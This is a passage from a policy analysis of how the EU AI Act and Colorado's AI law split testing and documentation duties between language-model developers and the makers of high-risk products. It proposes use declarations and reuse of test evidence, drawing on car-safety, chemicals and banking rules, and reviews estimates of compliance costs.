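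Pouget and Zuhdi also explain why a good test result may not carry over to a new setting. Engineers can check each component of conventional software, but they cannot do this with most machine-learning systems. They have to rely on tests, which reveal little about situations unlike those tested. A model that treats names fairly in short English CVs might not do so in long Portuguese ones.

A check before release can reveal serious weaknesses, particularly in security, and produce measurements that downstream companies could not obtain themselves, but it cannot establish that a product built on the model is fit for use in hiring. Developers also update their models often, so an assessor would have to repeat at least some of the tests for each important new version.

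### What the final Act requires of developers

The lawmakers kept two levels of duty for developers but dropped the conformity assessment. All developers must document their models and meet copyright duties, according to *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for products built on language models. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Article 53 excuses developers of open-source models from most of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

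A model falls into the upper level if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computer (*Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024).

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and that the article on fines took effect a year later. Developers therefore have to meet these duties well before the high-risk requirements begin.

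The result is fairly close to what Hacker and colleagues proposed. All developers have some basic duties, the high-risk requirements depend on the use, and companies have to share information. The main difference is that developers of the most capable models must manage systemic risks at the level of the model, such as a model helping many people carry out cyberattacks. They do not have to work through the list of high-risk uses.

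Neither level of duties covers what a conformity assessment covers:

| Requirement for a high-risk system | Nearest duty of a model developer | What remains for the product's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Assess and reduce systemic risks (most capable models only) | Risks to the people the product affects, such as unfair rejection |
| Data | Document the training data | Whether the data represent those people |
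| Documentation | Describe the model to the authorities and to companies that build on it | A technical file and instructions for the particular use |
| Logging | None | Records that let someone trace a decision |
| Human oversight | None | Whether staff can understand and reverse the output |
| Accuracy and robustness | Evaluate the model, test it against attacks and secure it (most capable models only) | Accuracy at the task, and robustness in the finished product |

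The data row matters most for the argument about access. The developer has to describe its training data but does not have to show that the data are representative of any particular group. The screener's maker has to show this for its own product, using the developer's description. ALLAI's complaint about dependence still applies, although the maker may find some of the bias by testing the finished screener on realistic applications.

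Developers also do not need the kind of quality management system that high-risk providers must have, as *Design of a Quality Management System based on the EU Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. A start-up choosing between two models will have no certificates to compare.

How much help the start-up gets depends on which model it chooses. If it builds its CV screener on one of the most capable models, the developer must have tested the model against attacks, but may never have tried it on a CV. If the start-up chooses a smaller, cheaper model below the threshold, the Act does not require the developer to test robustness or security. The start-up would have to do that testing itself and show the same accuracy and robustness for hiring as a competitor that used the larger model.

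## The case for declaring safe and unsafe uses at release

A model's developer could spare start-ups like this one some of their testing by publishing what it knows about the model. At release, it would list the uses it can foresee, state which it considers safe and which unsafe, and recommend ways for companies that build on the model to reduce the risks. One such measure would be to have a teacher recheck doubtful exam scripts.

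Declaring safe and unsafe uses requires less of the developer than a conformity assessment would. The developer would not have to show that its model is fit for every high-risk use, and downstream companies would still assess their own products. But the developer would have to commit itself in writing on whether particular uses are safe. If it has noticed that its model gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, it can disclose this once in the declaration. Otherwise every company that makes a CV screener has to discover the problem separately, and some will miss it.

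### Where the idea comes from

No single document appears to have launched the proposal. The gap it would fill was already visible in August 2021, when Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) responded to the European Commission's consultation on the draft AI Act in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*. They pointed out that one company could adapt another's general system, such as GPT-3, for legal or medical decisions, and that the draft did not make clear which company had to meet the requirements. They warned that this could create loopholes, and urged the Commission to work out how to identify and regulate high-risk uses of such systems before the systems became dominant.

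They did not suggest that developers declare uses, but one of their smaller recommendations comes fairly close. They wanted the article on robustness to mention mechanisms that stop a system from operating when its inputs or outputs fall outside a predefined "safe" range. Somebody has to define that range, and for a language model the definition would probably look a lot like a list of supported uses.

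The format predates the Act. In 2018 Matthew Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed FactSheets, documents in which the supplier of an AI service describes its purpose, performance, safety and security, and how the supplier tested it. They took the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, which manufacturers in many industries use to vouch for their own products without an outside certifier. But a manufacturer normally declares that its product conforms to a particular standard or regulation, and in 2018 hardly any existed for AI services, so a FactSheet was closer to a disclosure than to a promise of conformity.

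Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in a 2019 paper. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model, with a field for out-of-scope uses inspired partly by the warning labels on food and toys. Developers are also supposed to report results separately for different groups of people, since a good average can hide a failure for one group. The paper's two examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. Listing the wrong uses of a smile detector is fairly easy, but a language model has too many right and wrong uses to fit on a card.

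### What a usable declaration contains

Declaring a model "suitable for recruitment" would do little to help the maker of a CV screener, because recruitment ranges from drafting job advertisements to rejecting applicants. Each entry in the declaration has to name the task and what someone does with the output, for example "ranking applicants for a recruiter who reads only the top of the list". It also has to describe the people and the setting to which the results apply.

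The developer then reports, as evidence, what it tested, how many cases it used, which version of the model it tested, and how well the model performed for the worst-served group. It also states the conditions under which the result holds, such as a language, a maximum length or the presence of a reviewer.

Finally, someone has to apply each mitigation. "We recommend human oversight" could be addressed to the model's developer, the CV screener's maker or the recruiter. One company's mitigation also often depends on another's. A recruiter can read the rejected CVs only if the screener's maker has built a way to retrieve them, and the maker can rely on its own tests only if the developer gives warning before replacing the model.

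The labels "safe" and "unsafe" are too crude for this. A downstream company needs to know which of four situations it is in:

- The developer tested the use and supports it.
- The developer supports the use, but only under the conditions it states.
- The developer advises against the use, and gives its reason.
- The developer has not examined the use.

A company that adopts a use the developer advises against knows which problem it has to fix, and should be able to explain in its own risk management why that problem no longer applies. If the developer has not examined the use, the company has no finding to address, but it also has no evidence from the developer to start from.

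The developer should state that every use missing from the declaration belongs in the "not examined" group. Otherwise, a hurried reader who sees a list of six dangerous uses may assume that a seventh is safe, when nobody has tested it and perhaps nobody has thought of it.

If unlisted uses counted as approved, developers would also be answerable for uses they had never imagined, and their obvious defence would be to exclude nearly everything. Treating unlisted uses as prohibited would be no better, since it would block many harmless ones until the developer examined them. The label "not examined" neither permits nor forbids a use, and leaves the company that wants the use to produce the evidence. The same label should apply to a new version of the model until the developer has repeated its tests.

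### A sample declaration

Suppose the CV screener, the exam grader and the marketing tool all run on version 2.1 of one language model. Its developer might publish the following declaration, in which all the figures are invented:

| | Marketing copy | Exam marking | CV ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Tested and supported | Supported under conditions | Advised against |
| **Use** | Drafting product descriptions that an employee edits | Proposing marks for short history answers | Scoring or ordering applicants for a recruiter |
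| **People and setting** | Adult shoppers; English and German | Pupils aged 14 to 16 in Irish schools; answers in English of up to 200 words | Applicants for office jobs in Ireland and Germany |
| **Evidence** | Editors checked 2,000 drafts and found a false product claim in 3% | Examiners marked 4,000 answers. The model came within one mark of them on 91%, but on only 79% where English was not the pupil's first language | In 5,000 pairs of CVs that differed only in a two-year career break, the model gave the CV with the break a lower score in 68% |
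| **Conditions** | An employee checks every product claim | An examiner re-marks scripts near a grade boundary and all scripts by pupils with another first language | The developer found none that removed the difference |
| **Mitigation and who applies it** | The tool's maker displays the product data beside the draft | The grader's maker builds the re-marking queue, the school provides examiners, and the developer keeps version 2.1 available for the school year | The developer gives its test CVs to any company that still plans to build a screener |

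*Not examined: all other uses, languages and settings, and all later versions of the model.*

The maker of the marketing tool can build the check into its product and carry on. The grader's maker gets a useful start on its own conformity assessment, but if it sells to schools in Finland, it can learn very little from the 91%.

The declaration is bad news for the screener's maker, but it comes early and at little expense. The maker could choose another model, or limit its product to copying dates into a form. It could also hide the employment dates from the model, rerun the developer's test and see whether the difference disappears. The declaration only advises against the use. A ban would have to come from the licence or the terms of use, and its legal weight is a separate dispute.

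### What the law requires now

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give the companies that build on it enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which is mostly technical and includes the model's architecture, its input and output formats, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. Only a few items concern use: the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, the kinds of system that can incorporate it, and the acceptable use policy, which contains the developer's rules for customers.

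Annex XII does not specifically require a developer to report test results for a use or to recommend a mitigation. A known problem with career breaks still seems to be a limitation that Article 53 requires the developer to disclose, because the screener's maker can hardly meet its own duties without knowing about it. But a developer that supplied only the listed items could also argue that it had complied.

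The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that signatories can use to keep the required information in one place. The form comes a little closer to a declaration, because developers can use its field for intended uses to describe the uses they restrict or prohibit. However, they may describe either the intended uses or the restricted ones, so they can leave out the restrictions. The form's examples of intended uses, which include translation and customer support, are also very broad.

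Colorado law comes closest to requiring a declaration of uses, although legislators narrowed the requirement before it took effect. The state's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers of high-risk systems to describe the systems' reasonably foreseeable uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses, and to document how they evaluated the systems and what they did to reduce discrimination. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which requires developers to describe "the intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses" of their systems.

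The change from "foreseeable" to "intended" matters a great deal for general-purpose AI, because the maker of a chat assistant can easily foresee that employers will rank CVs with it without intending it. The new law also doesn't require the developer to describe how it evaluated the system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that legislators also removed the older law's risk-management and impact-assessment duties, after industry pressure and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI.

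Several useful requirements remain. A developer must disclose known limitations and the circumstances in which nobody should use the system. It must also give instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and human review, and notify customers within a reasonable time of important updates and changes to the intended use. Annex XII contains nothing as practical as the instructions for monitoring and review.

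The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed in August, would add some precision by requiring a developer to name the types of "consequential decision" for which it does and does not intend its system. These decisions concern matters such as jobs, education, housing, loans and health care. A company that builds a system for such decisions on another firm's language model would have to obtain that firm's documentation, as far as possible, and make it available to its own customers.

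The department circulated a revised draft of the rules on 6 October. The final rules had not been issued when the US Chamber of Commerce commented on that draft later in the month and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027 when Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reviewed it in *A view from DC* on 20 November.

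Even then, the developers of general-purpose models may not have to provide a statement. A developer has these disclosure duties only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for consequential decisions. The law also excludes the maker of a component that another company built into such a system without the maker's actual knowledge. The CV screener's maker would therefore have to write a statement, but often it would have no statement to pass on from the developer of the language model inside the screener, because that developer would not have to write one.

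| Part of a declaration | Annex XII | Model Documentation Form | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported uses | Intended tasks | Intended uses, or restricted uses instead | Intended uses |
| Uses advised against | Only through the acceptable use policy | Restricted uses, or intended uses instead | Known harmful or inappropriate uses |
| Test results for each use | No | No | No |
| Mitigations | No | No | Instructions for use, monitoring and human review |
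| Uses not examined | No | No | No |

The missing test results are the most serious gap. An employer in Denver could receive a statement that a CV screener is intended for hiring, but never learn how it performed in tests.

### Excluding too much and saying too little

The developer writes its own product's declaration, and its lawyers will read it first. The cheapest entry they could approve is a single line excluding all high-risk uses, because it requires no testing and may not lose the developer many sales if customers ignore it.

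The law can give developers more reason to declare safe and unsafe uses. Colorado's act does not cover a chat assistant that answers consumers' questions if its acceptable use policy prohibits consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. It is unclear whether that exemption would still apply once an employer had set the assistant up for hiring. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, developers are also generally not liable for discrimination when a customer uses a system outside its intended or documented use. In Europe, clearly excluding high-risk uses can release the maker of an AI system from its duty under Article 25 of the AI Act to help the new provider.

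A developer that tests its model on thousands of CVs and reports the career-break problem may therefore get no more protection than a competitor that tests nothing and adds one sentence forbidding use in hiring. If every developer just added that sentence, the start-up would find the same warning on every model and could not tell which was worst at reading CVs.

Some blanket exclusions are honest, however. A small developer that lacks the means to test its model for hiring has good reason to tell customers not to use it for that purpose. But the developer should have to give its reason, reporting the result if it found a problem and writing "not examined" if it never looked, even if its contract also prohibits the use. Customers could then distinguish a dangerous use from one that the developer merely wanted to avoid.

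The opposite failing is an entry too vague to be proved wrong. "Output may reflect bias in some contexts, so apply appropriate oversight" is true of every language model, so no customer could show that the developer had broken its word. Colorado's draft rule would help a little, because a developer would at least have to name the type of decision. A figure tied to a specific model version would help much more. If the company that makes the grader repeated the exam test and got 70% instead of 91%, the company would have grounds for a specific complaint.

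Someone also has to act on the complaint, and in Colorado only the attorney general can enforce the developer's duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the developer 60 days to fix a violation that can still be fixed. Crenshaw quotes the department's assurance that the attorney general will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". A developer might reasonably conclude that it can start with vague wording and improve it if asked.

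Regulators could also compare the declaration with the sales material, which counts under both the AI Act and Colorado's law. A developer whose documentation advises against using the system for hiring, but whose advertisements promote that use, should not benefit from the warning.

An outside auditor could deal with both failings by repeating a sample of the tests and asking why the developer had excluded a use. This kind of scrutiny has some expert support. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, including independent audits of models before release and outside assessment of how companies test for dangerous capabilities. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that the audits would be effective, and 63% to 83% agreed that the outside assessment would be.

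These figures don't show that auditing a declaration of uses would work. The survey concerned large-scale risks, although these included harmful bias and discrimination. It also assumed that each measure would be compulsory, well executed and competently supervised. Only 7.9% of the experts came from industry, and three of the authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for outside assessment. But the list of measures also includes the useful idea of combining a ban on high-stakes uses with checks on who the customers are. A developer required to make these checks would probably think harder before excluding a use just to be safe.

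A declaration also goes out of date. Suppose a school finds that the grader marks pupils with dyslexia harshly, and tells the grader's maker. The model's developer may never hear of it, and exam marking would keep its "supported" status. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), published by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the Act does not require downstream companies and the developers of models without systemic risk to share information about serious incidents with each other. A declaration would need both sides to have that duty, so that the developer could correct the entry and warn other makers of exam graders. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 70% to 91% of respondents agreed that incident reporting and the sharing of security information would be effective.

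### Starting from the customer's use

Even an honest and current declaration might run to hundreds of entries, and a small company would have to find the ones that apply to it. Researchers at IBM have built a prototype that takes a company's description of what it wants to do and looks up the relevant risks, models, tests and mitigations. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney et al., 2024) demonstrates the prototype on a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and offers advice.

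A language model first fills in a compliance questionnaire from the company's description, and the user confirms or corrects the type of task it has identified. The software links the answers to a catalogue of known AI risks and rates each risk as high, medium or low. It then compares the models available to the company, using their past test results and the company's limits on acceptable risk. If results are missing, it proposes further tests. The software gives the user a report that explains each risk and suggests mitigations, and stores it as a record of the decision.

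The choice of tests depends on the use. Daly and colleagues point out that checking for toxic language would be excessive if a model only extracts names and other details from documents, but matters if the model writes text for people to read. Two companies using the same model could therefore receive different lists of tests. The developer would not have to foresee either product, which removes one of the main difficulties with a declaration.

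The software's results depend on the information it is given. It builds its database partly by using a language model to extract information from technical documents, which the researchers acknowledge can introduce errors. A language model also rates the severity of the risks. In one example, it rated a privacy risk as medium, with the caveat that it lacked details about the personal data and the context that could raise the risk.

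The medical example also shows the limits of general tests. The report warns about toxic output, but a polite answer telling a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday would be worse. Detecting that failure requires testing the model on realistic medical cases. Similarly, a start-up that typed in "rank job applicants" might get the model's scores on a general test of social bias, but it would learn about the career breaks only if the developer or someone else had tested for them and published the result.

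## The case for reusing evidence about the model in each assessment

When a start-up finds a published test result on career breaks, repeating the whole test wastes the developer's work, but trusting the result is risky if the developer tested English CVs and the start-up sells in Portugal. A middle course is for the model's developer to state the conditions under which its evidence holds, and for each downstream provider to check whether its product meets those conditions and then test only what its own use adds.

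Pouget and Zuhdi recommend something similar. They want standards to guide downstream companies in evaluating general-purpose models, and compare this to IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software. A manufacturer that puts off-the-shelf software into a device must assess its safety, starting from the developer's documentation. If the documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer must add controls and do its own risk analysis and testing.

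The car and chemical industries have worked out the method in more detail. Nobody wrote their rules with language models in mind, so they are only an analogy for AI.

### Car parts designed without a car

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers normally start from the vehicle, list what could go wrong and derive requirements for each part. A company that sells the same microcontroller to many carmakers cannot do this, so the standard lets it develop a "safety element out of context", a reusable part designed using assumptions about the vehicles it will go into.

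The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German electrical industry association, explains how this works for software. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements, then develops and tests the part against them. It records these requirements in a safety manual, along with its assumptions of use, which are conditions the customer has to fulfil. The supplier also prepares evidence that the part meets the assumed requirements.

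The integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle system, must confirm that the assumed requirements match its own system's requirements and that the system fulfils the assumptions of use. If they don't match, the part is unsuitable or the integrator has to add safety measures. The integrator must also handle every requirement the part does not cover and justify any departure from the manual. ZVEI warns that companies considering such a part can easily overlook this work.

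The answers can differ even between similar machines. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, took a software component that moves a wheel loader's arm to a preset position and reused it in two loaders from the same product line:

| | Giant loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|
| **Where it works** | Closed construction sites | Often outside construction sites |
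| **Time to raise a full load** | About 10 seconds | About half that |
| **Top speed for automatic positioning** | 20 km/h | 10 km/h |
| **Is a precise stopping position a safety matter?** | No | Yes |

One assumed requirement was that the arm stop within 0.04 radians (a little over two degrees) of its target. The small loader needed a better angle sensor to meet the component's assumptions. For the giant loader, the researchers treated precision as an ordinary quality issue and left it out of the safety argument.

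Šljivo and colleagues also separate conditions that must hold in every machine, such as a speed limit of at most 20 km/h, from conditions that matter only in some. The same distinction would suit a language model. Every customer must use the version the developer tested, but only those who sell in Portugal need results for Portuguese.

Skipping these checks can be disastrous. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996 because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed.

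A reusable part may also have functions that a particular vehicle doesn't need. ISO 26262 allows this if the integrator can ensure those functions stay switched off. A CV screener has the same problem on a much larger scale, because it needs almost none of its language model's capabilities.

Little of this is required by law. The guidance on these parts is in Part 10 of ISO 26262, which is informative only, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012). The pressure to follow it comes mainly from the buyer. ISO 26262 requires a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, and a carmaker will struggle to complete one if a supplier provides no evidence. The two companies can also agree on who does which safety work in a development interface agreement. Kurt Schuler of the chip-design supplier Arteris IP, quoted in Embedded Computing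 Design's *Managing functional safety in complex automotive supply chains*, considered the role of this agreement one of the most important things in the standard.

### Chemicals and their uses

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires a similar division of work. Suppose a manufacturer sells a hazardous solvent for cleaning metal in closed tanks, and a workshop wants to spray it in an open room.

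1. The manufacturer assesses the uses it has identified. For each one it writes an exposure scenario, which describes the conditions of safe use, such as closed equipment or a certain level of ventilation. It attaches these to the safety data sheet that goes to customers, and also tells them which uses it advises against.
2. The workshop compares its own use and working conditions with the sheet, and finds that open spraying is not covered.
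3. The workshop can adopt the manufacturer's conditions, ask the manufacturer to cover spraying, assess the use itself, or change its supplier, substance or process. The European Chemicals Agency sets out these options in ECHA's *About Exposure Scenarios*.
4. If the workshop asks, it must do so in writing and give enough detail for an assessment. For a registered substance, the manufacturer has to assess the use within a month or before the next delivery, whichever is later. If it cannot support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must explain why in writing to the workshop and the agency, and must include those reasons with anything it goes on supplying.
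5. If the workshop assesses the use itself, it estimates workers' exposure under the actual conditions and checks that this is below the limit value. It must report to the agency before it starts or continues the use.

REACH Online's copy of *Article 37* contains the right to ask and the duty to answer, and its *Article 38* contains the duty to report. The chemical distributors' association Fecc (2020) says customers have twelve months from receiving the substance's registration number to bring a use into compliance.

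"Advised against" does not mean "forbidden" under REACH. ECHA's *About a Downstream User Chemical Safety Report (DU CSR)* lists situations in which a customer may want to do its own assessment. One is that the use is advised against but the customer thinks it has the risk under control. Another is that the customer wants to keep the use secret from its supplier.

A company that uses less than one tonne of the substance a year does not have to write the full safety report. It still has to consider the risks, apply suitable measures and notify the agency. A similar rule might suit the 30-employee firm that ranks bookkeepers with a chat assistant. The firm could manage a short notification, and the authorities would at least know that such uses exist.

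The customer's right to an answer would be even more useful for AI than for chemicals. A model developer can leave "ranking job applicants" under "not examined" indefinitely. Under a rule modelled on REACH, the maker of a CV screener could describe its product and require the developer either to assess that use or to explain why it won't. A popular developer would receive many such requests, but one answer could serve every company planning the same use.

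National inspectors generally enforce REACH gently. Taylor (2019) reported in the trade press that they carried out 898 inspections in 29 countries in a joint project on exposure scenarios and safety data sheets. They found 296 infringements and took 665 measures, of which 69% were verbal or written advice, 16% administrative orders and 4% fines, according to ECHA's *Enforcement project calls for improved safety information to protect workers*. ECHA's *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018) cautions that the results may not represent the whole market, because the inspectors chose companies and substances that suited the project.

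### How banks approve each use of a model

Banks do something similar within a single organisation. A bank might build a model that predicts which mortgage borrowers will default, and later want to use it for car loans. Under the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued in April 2026, validation generally comes before a model's first use. Reviewers examine the design and assumptions and compare the model's output with actual outcomes. When the bank extends the model to another use, it should consider analysing that use separately and should review its controls. The regulators reason that even a sound model can be risky if a bank misapplies it. A bank that buys a model should have it validated too, even if the vendor withholds the code and data.

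The guidance is a weak precedent in law. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI.

Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, describe how a bank could manage the risks of language models. They work at the US bank Wells Fargo but give their own views. Their framework builds on the 2011 guidance, which the regulators have since replaced (Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026)). The process starts with a proposed use, which the bank rates for risk. Developers then choose and test a model for that use, and a separate validation team reviews their work, runs its own tests and decides whether to approve the tool.

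The tests vary with the task. If the bank wants summaries of customers' phone calls, the team checks whether the summaries are complete, accurate and fluent. For a chatbot that retrieves research for credit memos, the team checks, for example, whether the retrieved documents are relevant and support the answer. Both tools could use the same language model, which would then go through both sets of tests.

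This differs somewhat from validating a model once and adding uses later, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues want the bank to evaluate the underlying model for the intended use. They also consider it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of the model's training data. A bank could presumably still reuse a security review of the model for both tools. It would need separate records for the model and for each use, and the Singapore regulator's review of banks' practice, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), defines an AI model, system and use case separately.

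The process is binding because the validation team can refuse approval. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also suggest locking a tool to its approved task and keeping records of how staff use it. An office manager could not use a tool locked to summarising complaints to rank job applicants. The developer of a general chat assistant has no comparable authority over its customers.

### What the AI Act offers

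The AI Act contains some of the same elements. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component must specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For a CV screener, a useful agreement with the model's developer would state:

- which version of the model the evidence covers, and how long that version will stay available
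- the test results, with the conditions under which they hold
- whether the maker can have the test material and run further tests
- how much warning the developer will give before a change.

The Act does not specify these terms, and a start-up may struggle to get them. A carmaker that buys millions of chips can insist on evidence, but a start-up usually accepts a large developer's standard terms or goes elsewhere. The Act as adopted in 2024 does not list Article 25 among the breaches that carry its standard fines, so enforcement could depend on national penalties. The Commission may recommend voluntary model terms, which would probably help small companies most.

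Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the requirement for a written agreement, but it doesn't exempt developers of open general-purpose models. A start-up that downloads such a model therefore seems to need a written agreement with the developer, who may not know the start-up exists.

Once the maker has the developer's results, it can include them in the technical file, which must describe any pre-trained systems from other companies and how the maker used or changed them. But the results create no presumption that the screener conforms. The maker still signs the declaration of conformity and is responsible for it.

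A company with several products can also reuse its own work, because one quality management system under Article 17 can cover them all. The Act's notified-body procedure expressly allows for this by having the provider list every system that its quality management system covers, but the notified body still examines the technical documentation for each one. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report, includes a clause on sampling, which means assessing a representative system. That could help a company that sells thirty similar screeners for different trades. None of this carries over from one company to another, however, so a developer's procedures do not count as its customer's.

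### What the CV screener's maker can reuse

Suppose the developer supplies evidence for version 2.1 of its model, gathered on English CVs of up to three pages. The maker's assessment has to answer questions like these. The Act does not sort the questions this way, and some of the answers are debatable.

| Question | Does the model evidence settle it? | What the maker does |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is inside, and where did its training data come from? | Yes | Confirms the version and adds the description to the technical file |
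| Has the developer protected the model against theft and tampering on its own servers? | Yes | Checks that the report is current |
| Does the screener obey instructions hidden in a CV? | Partly | Repeats the attacks on the finished product, with real file formats |
| Does it read qualifications correctly? | Partly | Tests the job titles and layouts that its customers receive |
| Does it mark people down for career breaks or foreign degrees? | Partly | Runs the developer's test CVs through the finished ranking |
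| Which risks does the screener create? | Partly | Starts from the model's known failings and adds the risks of hiring |
| Do the test data represent the applicants? | No | Collects CVs from the relevant jobs and countries |
| How large a difference between groups is acceptable? | No | Sets a threshold before testing |
| Can recruiters understand and reverse a ranking? | No | Builds the controls and tries them out with recruiters |
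| Can someone trace a decision later? | No | Records the CV, the score, the model version and the recruiter's action |

Evidence about the model completely settles few questions, and it does not fully settle any of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Most of the saving probably comes from reusing the tests in the rows marked "partly", because they are hard to design and need many cases. The amount of money saved depends on how much the products overlap.

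A developer's test can be more useful than its result. The career-break figure in the invented declaration is weak evidence about a screener that hides employment dates from the model, but the screener's maker can still run the developer's test CVs through the finished product.

The maker has to check that the conditions behind a result match its own use before relying on it. If it sells in Portugal, the figures for reading English CVs no longer apply, and it must do its own tests or find a model with better evidence. If the only mismatch is that some academics send ten-page CVs, it could pass those CVs to a recruiter unranked. It would then be changing its use to fit the conditions, as the workshop would by giving up spraying and buying a closed tank.

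### Where the analogies weaken

A solvent is equally toxic in every workshop, and workshops differ mainly in how much of it people breathe in. The loader component's precision depends on a few things engineers can measure, such as sensor accuracy. But nobody has a complete list of the conditions that affect a language model's output. A longer instruction or an unusual CV template might change the ranking even though every stated assumption still holds.

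Pouget and Zuhdi note that general-purpose models can give very different outputs for similar inputs. They add that IEC 61508, the general safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, recommends against AI in safety-critical systems because engineers cannot verify its components closely enough. The method therefore comes from a family of standards that advises caution about AI. Experiments are needed to establish how well a model's test results carry over to a finished product.

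Models also change more often than chemicals or car parts, sometimes under the same product name. A contract that fixes the version would help, and a start-up that runs an open model on its own servers can keep it unchanged indefinitely. The start-up could then keep using its evidence about the model, but would miss later improvements, including security fixes.

The workshop's assessment ends by comparing an exposure with a limit value. Hiring has no agreed limit for unequal treatment by software. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the people who write the European standards were reluctant to set such thresholds for fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Two makers with the same evidence could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

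Separate assessments can also miss harm that builds up across products, even for chemicals. A group of chemists argued in 2026 that EU rules focus mainly on single substances and intentional mixtures, although chemicals that are each within their limits can together exceed a safe total (The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026)). CV screeners built on one model could cause similar harm, since each might pass its assessment with the same small bias. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, banks should consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, but a conformity assessment under the AI Act covers one system at a time.

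## What separate assessments cost

If 300 companies build high-risk products on one language model, each will pay for its own assessment, and they will repeat some of the same tests. How much money this wastes depends on what an assessment costs, and published estimates range from a few thousand euros to €600,000. Most of that range comes from differences in what the estimates include. All are forecasts, since no company has yet had to complete an assessment, and some come from organisations that were campaigning to change the law.

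### The Commission's figures and their critics

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verifying that the system complies would add €3,000 to €7,500.

These figures drew on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS carried out for the Commission with two consultancies. The study estimated how much working time a company would spend on each of five requirements: training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The total came to 17% of a system's cost, or about €29,000 for a €170,000 system. That figure is for a company that does none of this work already, which presumably explains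 much of the gap between the study's figure and the Commission's.

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of conformity assessment separately from the cost of compliance, using two procedures that involve a notified body. The consultancy Intellera (2022) also separated the two costs when it adapted the study to smaller companies, using a 150-person firm as its example. The distinction matters because the final Act lets the makers of the CV screener and the exam grader use internal control, so they don't need to buy a certificate.

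The study soon drew less attention than two much larger estimates by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that considered the draft Act far too restrictive. He calculated that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years, and a small or medium-sized company up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. The study's researchers replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although they expected only about 10% of systems to be high-risk. That correction alone reduces €31 billion to about €3 billion, or roughly €600 million a year.

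They thought the €400,000 was probably the sum of two other figures in their study, €330,000 for setting up a quality management system and €71,400 for maintaining it for a year. The €330,000 was the top of their estimated range, which began at €193,000, and they pointed out that only a company without such a system would pay the full amount. A Commission official also told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 claim was false.

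The Commission's cost figures leave out quality management. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system, so including the cost would be "misleading". This is believable for a medical device manufacturer, which needs one under the law for its own sector, but much less so for a start-up that writes instructions for a language model and sells the result as a CV screener. Quality management may be that start-up's largest compliance expense.

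Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that the study's labour cost of €32 an hour was too low. The Commission has since used €40 for similar work, so the objection seems fair. Voss also calculated that quality management would take 40% of an average small or medium-sized company's profit, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a 10% margin. But most such companies are far smaller. A company with a turnover of €1 million and the same margin would need two to three years' profit just to set the system up.

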